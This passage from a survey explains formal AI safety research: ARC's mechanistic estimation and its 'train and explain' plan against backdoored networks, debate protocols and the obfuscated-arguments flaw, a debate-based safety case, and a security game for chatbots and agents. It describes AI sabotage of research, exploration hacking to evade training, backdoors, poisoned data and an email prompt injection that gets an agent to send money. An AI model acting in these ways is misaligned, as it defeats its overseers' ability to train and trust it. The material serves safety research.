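The matching sampling principle makes this ambition more exact. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator G such that, for every setting θ of the network's parameters, some explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ lets G do the following for any tolerance ε:

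1. finish in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times;
2. have a mean squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve;
3. work mechanistically.

In this simple form, the explanation could just state the answer. Neyman and colleagues therefore give the network a second input, c, and ask G for the average output at a randomly chosen c. There can be exponentially many values of c, so a short explanation can't list an answer for each.

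Ordinary sampling already satisfies the first two conditions, so the principle depends entirely on the third, for which ARC has only its rule of thumb about unexamined behavior.

Neyman and colleagues ask G only to match sampling because some networks have little structure for it to exploit. For example, if a circuit's output depends irregularly on its first ten input bits, and G has time to check 512 of the 1,024 possibilities, G can do only slightly better than sampling. They hope an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have more structure. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

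The table shows its three main forms.

| Form | Source of the network | Source of the explanation | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case | Random parameters | None needed | Proved for some wide random networks |
| Worst case | Any parameters, however chosen | A helper with unlimited computing time | No general proof |
| "Train and explain" | A training algorithm | A second algorithm that sees the same random choices and takes about as long | Partial results for two-layer networks |

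### Counting prime factors in two ways

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center explains "mechanistic" with the Liouville function λ, which is +1 if a number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. Repeated factors count separately, so λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

Suppose someone computes λ at 1,000 random numbers and gets +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480, for a total of 40. The sampling estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04, because it assumes that the other numbers follow the same pattern. The mechanistic estimator presumes that λ averages 0 and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Under that presumption, the 1,000 known values give no information about the rest, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Both methods can use randomly chosen numbers, and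 they differ only in their assumptions about the unchecked ones.

If the values of λ behave like coin tosses, their true average is typically about 0.00003 from 0. The mechanistic estimate would be wrong by about that much, whereas an estimate from 1,000 random samples is typically wrong by about 0.03.

The estimator relies on two assumptions. The first is that the average of λ approaches 0, which mathematicians proved long ago. The second is independence, which the ARC researcher described as unproved but a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and independent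 mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

The theorem shows that the sum of λ up to N grows hardly faster than √N, as it would for coin tosses. This is good support for the mechanistic estimate of the average when N is large. The individual values aren't strictly independent, though. For example, λ(6) = λ(2) × λ(3). Someone could give the estimator a relationship like this as advice. ARC claims only that whenever the presumption of independence fails badly, some argument would explain the failure and correct the estimate.

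### Passing cumulants through a random network

ARC's clearest success so far is in the average case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and applying an activation function. Its algorithm takes the weights of one random network and estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

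The method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu had introduced for simpler calculations. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from normal. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, calculates how each layer changes them, and reads off the average at the end.

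For example, a very small network could have two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the output is ReLU applied to their difference. The true average output is 0.282.

| Information about the difference | Estimated output |
|---|---|
| Average (0) | 0 |
| Average and variance (0.682) | 0.329 |
| Average, variance and fourth cumulant (0.559) | 0.313 |

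The third cumulant is 0 here because the difference is symmetric. The estimates are still poor because the difference of two ReLUs isn't very close to normal. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of values, so its total is much closer to normal and a few orders of cumulants are enough.

A naive version of the algorithm fails even in wide networks. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, so the method can approximate them with little computation. But the variance of each neuron doesn't shrink, so Wu and colleagues treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

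With the corrections, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, their best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same error, if that error is small enough. At any fixed depth, their method is therefore more efficient than sampling once the network is wide enough.

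Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the right answers. For the same amount of computation, the best versions of their method had an error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller on networks with four. On networks with eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The current code spends most of its running time on minor steps that they expect to speed up.

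The results for rare events matter most for ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the output was 1 only if a neuron's value exceeded 3. With 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than always guessing 0 for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. With similar compute, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, though only in random networks.

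Training is harder. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights.

ARC has also matched sampling on problems other than neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three such problems: estimating the fraction of space that satisfies a set of random linear inequalities, the number of solutions to a random logic problem, and the permanent of a random matrix.

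### A public contest

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to improve on its results. ARC conceded in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average outputs. The contest's host, AIcrowd, scores programs by their error and the computation they use.

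This scoring rule is as easy to check as the winning condition of a security game, partly because it leaves out the word "mechanistic". Contestants may use sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

The first main phase didn't support that expectation. The best methods on its networks, which were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reviewed the contestants' write-ups. One team's improved cumulant method had 77% less error than ARC's way of tracking third-order cumulants, but still almost eight times the error of a good sampling method. Another contestant proved that, in an idealized model of these networks, the leading way of choosing 66,048 input directions is within 0.03% of the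 best possible, as long as the choice is fixed in advance and no direction has negative weight.

The organizers then made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which they expected to favor cumulant methods. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry built on Wu and colleagues' method that ranked around tenth in September. Claude wrote all of the entry's code under one person's direction. After adjusting for compute, 504aldo measured an error about 200 times lower than with pure sampling. The results of the two phases fit Wu and colleagues' theory that their method works better in wider, shallower networks, but they don't show that mechanistic methods can match sampling in deep networks.

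The entry also shows why the missing definition matters. To save computation, it replaces part of the fourth-order cumulants with a multiple of the covariances, using constants fitted to eight sample networks. On a strict reading of ARC's rule of thumb, this isn't mechanistic, because it assumes other networks resemble those eight. But most of the calculation follows from the weights of the network being analyzed, and the rule has no threshold for how much fitting is too much.

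### Obfuscation and the plan to watch training

Random weights contain no secrets, but in the worst case an adversary chooses the weights and could use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide how the network works. The ARC researcher accepts that analyzing only the finished weights would be hopeless in that case.

Obfuscation doesn't necessarily refute the worst-case form of the principle, because that form lets a helper with unlimited time write the explanation. For the backdoored circuit described earlier, the explanation could include the original program and the secret key. The verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture might accept the same advice, since it could repeat the obfuscation and compare the result with the circuit. However, the explanation is useless in practice if nobody can find it.

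The "train and explain" form is meant to solve this problem. A second algorithm receives the same random choices as the training algorithm, so it would see any secret key that training used. It builds the explanation while the model trains, in about the same amount of time. Neyman and colleagues estimate that this would roughly double the cost of training, which they consider well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

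Unlike the verifier, the estimator has to trust its explanation. Neyman and colleagues defend this with the example of a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. The explaining algorithm can report that the network is unusual, but it can't give a short proof, because the only evidence is the long search. Trust is reasonable if developers run the explaining algorithm themselves. But it leaves the estimator unprotected against someone who supplies misleading explanations, which was the problem with selective arguments.

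ARC's plan for aligning a powerful AI follows from this form. Developers would:

1. watch training and record each piece of structure as the model acquires it;
2. turn these records into advice for a mechanistic estimator;
3. estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe on the inputs it is likely to receive;
4. train the model to lower that estimate.

If the model learned a scientific fact that people don't know, the advice would include it, so an evil plan that relied on that fact would raise the estimate. The developers wouldn't need to have seen a catastrophe. This goes further than the training record that ARC suggested for the backdoor game, because it specifies what the defender should do with the record.

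Most of the plan still has to be worked out. By 2025, Neyman and colleagues had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. Their explanation is a set of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial. They believed they could learn the coefficients during training, but they still needed an efficient way to add up the resulting infinite series.

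For larger models, the ARC researcher suspects that advice should be a kind of compressed description. For example, AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself, can be reproduced from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, but only by repeating the whole training process. More useful advice might be a series of longer programs that run faster.

Real inputs raise another difficulty, since researchers can't calculate from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework. The researcher would allow sampling here, reasoning that training may have shaped the model to fool people, but only deliberate poisoning would have shaped the world's data that way. ARC has also spent little time recently on deciding which behavior the estimator should count as good.

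The researcher says the most important step, using structure as advice, rests on "half-baked thoughts". ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of it. The researcher would consider a good example in a simple model of computation a huge win, and continued failure to find one "a huge red flag".

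## Debate and security games for deployed AI systems

ARC had to invent its own definitions of an explanation and an anomaly, but other researchers have started from existing definitions. The definition of debate, in which two AIs argue and a weaker judge decides who won, is based on interactive proofs in complexity theory. A newer framework for chatbots and AI agents is modeled on a cryptographic security game.

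### One prover or two

An interactive proof is complete if an honest prover can almost always convince a much weaker verifier of a true statement. It is sound if no prover, however powerful, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

Debate adds a second prover. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is "yes" and Bob argues that it is "no". A debate protocol is complete if an honest Alice usually wins when the answer is yes, whatever Bob does. It is sound if an honest Bob usually wins when the answer is no, whatever Alice does. The dishonest debater corresponds to the adversary in a security game.

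The second prover helps when the verifier depends on human judgment. The strongest theorems about single provers apply only to computations that someone has written out mathematically. Nobody can do this for a question such as whether a clause in a contract is fair, so theorists treat the people who answer it as an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that a single prover is not enough for some computations that use an oracle. If a result depends on a million judgments and a mistake in any one would change it, a verifier with a single prover has to check them all.

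Debate assumes that the two AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) wanted an alternative, and in *How to Avoid Debate* they found single-prover protocols for computations that tolerate some mistakes. If a result stays the same unless more than 1% of the judgments are wrong, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 1% of them to change it, and about 460 random checks would catch this with 99% probability. The full protocol is more complicated because some questions depend on earlier answers.

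### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs to win debates. Two AIs see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they said researchers would have to test in each setting.

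One example is counting primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to give a count for each half, and says four for 1–8 and three for 9–16. Bob knows that the count for 9–16 is wrong and challenges it. Alice splits that count into two for 9–12 and one for 13–16, and Bob challenges 9–12. She then claims one prime in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob challenges 9–10, so Alice has to say that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

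The judge only had to add small numbers and test one number. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a debate would need only about a thousand splits. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks a single AI's answer without a debate can only settle questions in NP.

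This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing time. To challenge the right range, Bob has to know the exact number of primes in it, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. They called their complexity results "analogies only". They also ran a small experiment in which two AIs competed to convince a weak image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

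### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a way for a dishonest debater with limited computing time to win, which had come up in experiments with human debaters. Suppose n is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that n is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of n.

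Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. To win, he has to choose a false one, then the right part of its range, and so on until he reaches a factor. This would require him to factor n, the problem that protects RSA. Lying takes Alice almost no effort, and Bob can't refute the lie even though he is certain it is false.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, a counterexample to the claim about lying and refuting, at least for debaters with realistic limits. A judge could also run the fast test, so nobody would be fooled about this particular n. But an AI may be confident of other answers for reasons it can't show to a judge.

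### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) responded with a stricter definition. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited time. The definition also counts how many human judgments the judge needs.

In their simplest protocol for this, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For work with T steps, the honest debaters need time proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgments doesn't depend on T. Alice can't win with her ten ranges, because she would have to write out a check of every number in them.

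The judge doesn't have to read much either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for any function computed by a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob uses 20 bits to name one for the judge to check. The judge reads those 20 bits, that gate's output and its two inputs, or 23 bits in total. This result again allows debaters unlimited computing power.

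People don't always agree, so the 2023 paper also treats human judgments as random. In its example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore includes a number K that limits how sensitive the task is. If no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K·δ. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even with K = 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million judgments to settle one objection.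 Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version of this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

The biggest restriction is that the AI must be able to write a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. For a large change to a program, the AI would have to document why every piece of the code works.

### Estimating where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back the short debates of 2018 but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Before the first round, he gives a probability for the original claim. Each round then has five steps.

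1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the subclaims support the claim. Alice gains on average if Bob's new estimates differ from his old one in the direction she named, and Bob loses the same amount.
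5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the random draw.

Bob can now say that n is certainly not prime and that each of the ten ranges has a 10% chance of containing n's smallest factor. These estimates are consistent. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range that doesn't contain it, and Bob's estimate for that range is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his estimate for each smaller range is off by about one point, so she can't find a large error to profit from.

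Bob can also use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims, all of them true. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion.

The theorem therefore requires a condition called ρ-stability. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, however the errors are correlated. For the argument with ten necessary subclaims, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that eight out of twelve studies found that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority did. Her claim fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of this is at most 4%, so ρ is 4.

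With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose argument is stable earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. If she answers only a fraction a of questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to a/ρ^(d+1) plus a small margin. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0039, while an Alice who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.0031 plus the margin. Training would have to detect this small difference. Bob's guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may make an honest Alice lose a debate she deserved to win, but it doesn't help her lie.

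The margin also requires more computation from Bob. The bound on his computation, measured in calls to Alice, contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For twelve subclaims, this factor is about 69 billion. This is awkward because stable arguments tend to have many subclaims that each matter little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. Their proof constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training would find him.

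An earlier version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, replaced the conditional probabilities with the separate probability of each subclaim, and joined the corrected version of July 2026 as co-authors. As with Rackoff's example against the definition for shared keys, the definition was exact enough for others to find the faulty line and repair it.

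The table compares what the three proposals guarantee and what they cost.

| | Original debate (2018) | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Prover-estimator debate (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The right answer with perfect play | The honest side wins at least 60% of the time | Right answers to nearly all questions once both players play well |
| Honest debater's computation | Unlimited | Slightly more than the task itself, times K² | For Bob, a multiple of Alice's that grows exponentially with q |
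| Dishonest debater's computation | Unlimited | Unlimited | Alice's is limited; Bob's is not |
| Work for the judge | Polynomial time | A number of human judgments that grows with K² | One human judgment per debate |
| Main condition | Debaters can solve extremely hard problems | The AI can write out a complete argument | A stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer |

### From a theorem to a trained model

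All three theorems concern strategies in a game, whereas developers work with neural networks. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what such an argument would need if developers used prover-estimator debate. Their hypothetical system is an AI researcher that works in an offline data center for about 12 hours at a time and then sends out a paper. The risk is that it sabotages the research.

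The developer would have to show that training reached a point where neither player could do much better by changing its strategy. An AI could prevent this by deliberately not trying certain strategies, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and don't know how to rule it out. They suggest continuing to train Bob while Alice stays fixed, to see whether her reward falls. They also suggest using ARC's heuristic explanations to find out why training stopped improving.

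Next, the developer would have to show that playing well means giving correct answers. The theorem about debate would supply part of this, but it takes human judgment as the standard of truth. The judges' random mistakes should average out, but the AI would learn to exploit any bias they all share. An argument could also use a word in different senses in two subclaims, of which the judge would see only one. Some true claims, such as a good researcher's sense of which project will succeed, may have no step-by-step argument. Buhl and colleagues had no evidence yet that typical research questions are stable.

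The AI also has to stay honest after training. Their answer is to keep debating its actions and retraining it while it works.

Finally, a few errors must not be enough to cause a disaster, because the theorem limits only the average error rate. A model with a backdoor that affects one input in a million would easily meet that limit. If the AI takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, that is about ten bad actions, and the developer has to assume that the AI chose those ten to do as much damage as possible. The data center is therefore reset after each run, which makes it harder for the AI to spread a plan over many runs.

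Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The corrected 2026 theorem fills one gap in the argument, but its paper says many others remain. Even a complete argument would not resolve the ELK report's worry that people could miss facts an AI had learned.

### A security game for chatbots and agents

Villa and colleagues describe any AI system with two algorithms, LEARN and INFER. LEARN turns training data into a model, in one or more rounds. INFER takes the model, a prompt and a context, and returns a result. The context can include the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and the output of other programs. A set of flags determines what an attacker may do besides choosing the prompt.

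| Flag | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| see_model | Inspect the model | A model with public weights |
| black_box | Query the model before attacking | A chatbot that anyone can use |
| inject_learn | Change the training data | A backdoor planted through poisoned data |
| inject_infer | Choose the context | Instructions hidden in an email |

The predicate φ is a yes-or-no test of whether a result is acceptable (correct, useful and harmless) for its prompt and context. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize their unread emails, and one email contains an instruction to send $1,000 to a stranger. A summary satisfies φ, but sending the money doesn't.

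The completeness game measures how the system performs without an attack. After honest training, an efficient algorithm that hasn't seen the model chooses a prompt and a context. The system is p-complete if the result satisfies φ with probability at least p, whichever algorithm makes the choice. In the security game, an attacker uses the permitted flags and wins if the result violates φ. Its advantage is

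Pr[the attacker wins] − (1 − p).

If p is 0.95 and the attacker gets an unacceptable result 7% of the time, its advantage is 0.02.

A low advantage means little unless p is high, because a system that always gives unacceptable results has p = 0, and no attacker has a positive advantage against it. High completeness is also very hard to achieve, because the algorithm that chooses the prompt can have a known bad prompt built in. If one prompt reliably defeats every model that the training process produces, p is close to 0.

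The game also excludes trivial wins. An attacker who can change all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly, then win by asking whether they can. A second predicate, ψ, is supposed to recognize such cases, but Villa and colleagues specify only what information it should use. ψ isn't needed if the attacker can't change the training data, but for poisoned data and backdoors, an outsider needs both φ and ψ to decide who won.

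### Secret training data and a useful model

Villa and colleagues also argue that keeping training data secret conflicts with completeness. They use an existing secrecy game that resembles the two-message game for encryption. The adversary supplies n − 1 of the n training examples, along with two candidates for the last one. A coin flip decides which candidate goes into the training data, and the adversary has to guess from the trained model which one was used.

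The proof concerns a model that labels pictures as cats or dogs. Someone reverses the labels in the training data one at a time until the model has learned to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". If the model was accurate both before and after, its behavior must have changed at some point, and an adversary could detect the change. This is another hybrid argument, and it shows that if no adversary can guess the coin with probability above ½ + ε, the model's completeness is at most ½ + n·ε.

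With 10,000 pictures and ε at one in a million, the model can be right at most 51% of the time. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is 10.5, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The conflict therefore holds for the negligible advantages that cryptographers usually require, but the proof doesn't rule out a weaker kind of secrecy. The proof also assumes that the system works equally well whichever label means "cat", so the answer can't be built in before training. Villa and colleagues suggest removing private data before training, handling it separately, or making secrecy part of φ.

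### Proving two parts secure separately

The main theorem divides φ into two requirements, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A "creative" AI proposes results that meet one requirement, and a "boring" AI rejects any that fail the other. If each part meets its requirement with probability at least 0.99, the combined system should meet both with probability at least 0.98. An attacker's advantage against the combined system should be at most the sum of the advantages against the parts.

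The proof is a reduction. Someone who has an attacker against the whole system but wants to attack only the creative AI can train a boring AI themselves and run the attacker against the pair. The same method works for attacking only the boring AI, by training a creative AI to pair with it.

This proof sketch leaves out one case. Suppose the creative AI gives a useful but dangerous answer and the boring AI correctly rejects it. The user then receives an empty reply. If φ counts that reply as unhelpful, the combination has failed even though both parts worked correctly. The theorem therefore holds only if φ accepts justified refusals.

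It also needs a working boring AI, which Villa and colleagues expect to be about as complex as the creative one. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, cryptographers Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove limits on external filters that hold for any definition of harm.

### The value of a proof about an undefined predicate

Villa and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on what φ contains, so it applies to any definition of harm, even though they call φ "not implementable". A designer can use the theorem to show that two separately tested parts are safe to combine. The definitions are also exact enough to criticize, as the missing case about refusals shows.

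But the theorem can't show that any real system is safe. It assumes that the parts satisfy their predicates, and nobody can prove this when a predicate can't be written down. The proof also holds for a bad φ. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that if a developer wants a model to claim that elephants can fly, the claim meets the design goals. And because φ is applied to one result at a time, it can miss harm spread over several requests. Villa and colleagues make a similar criticism of Conseca, a system that checks each of an agent's actions separately and can miss a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps.

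Debate also depends on something nobody can define, since its oracle stands for human judgment. But the judge in a debate can ask a person questions, and the theorems give the number needed. In Villa and colleagues' game, φ is used only to decide the winner. Developers could ask people to apply φ to a sample of results, but this would measure the system's performance only against the attacks the developers tried. To cover every efficient attacker, they would need a reduction showing that an attacker must solve a hard problem to make a model misbehave, and Villa and colleagues don't propose one.
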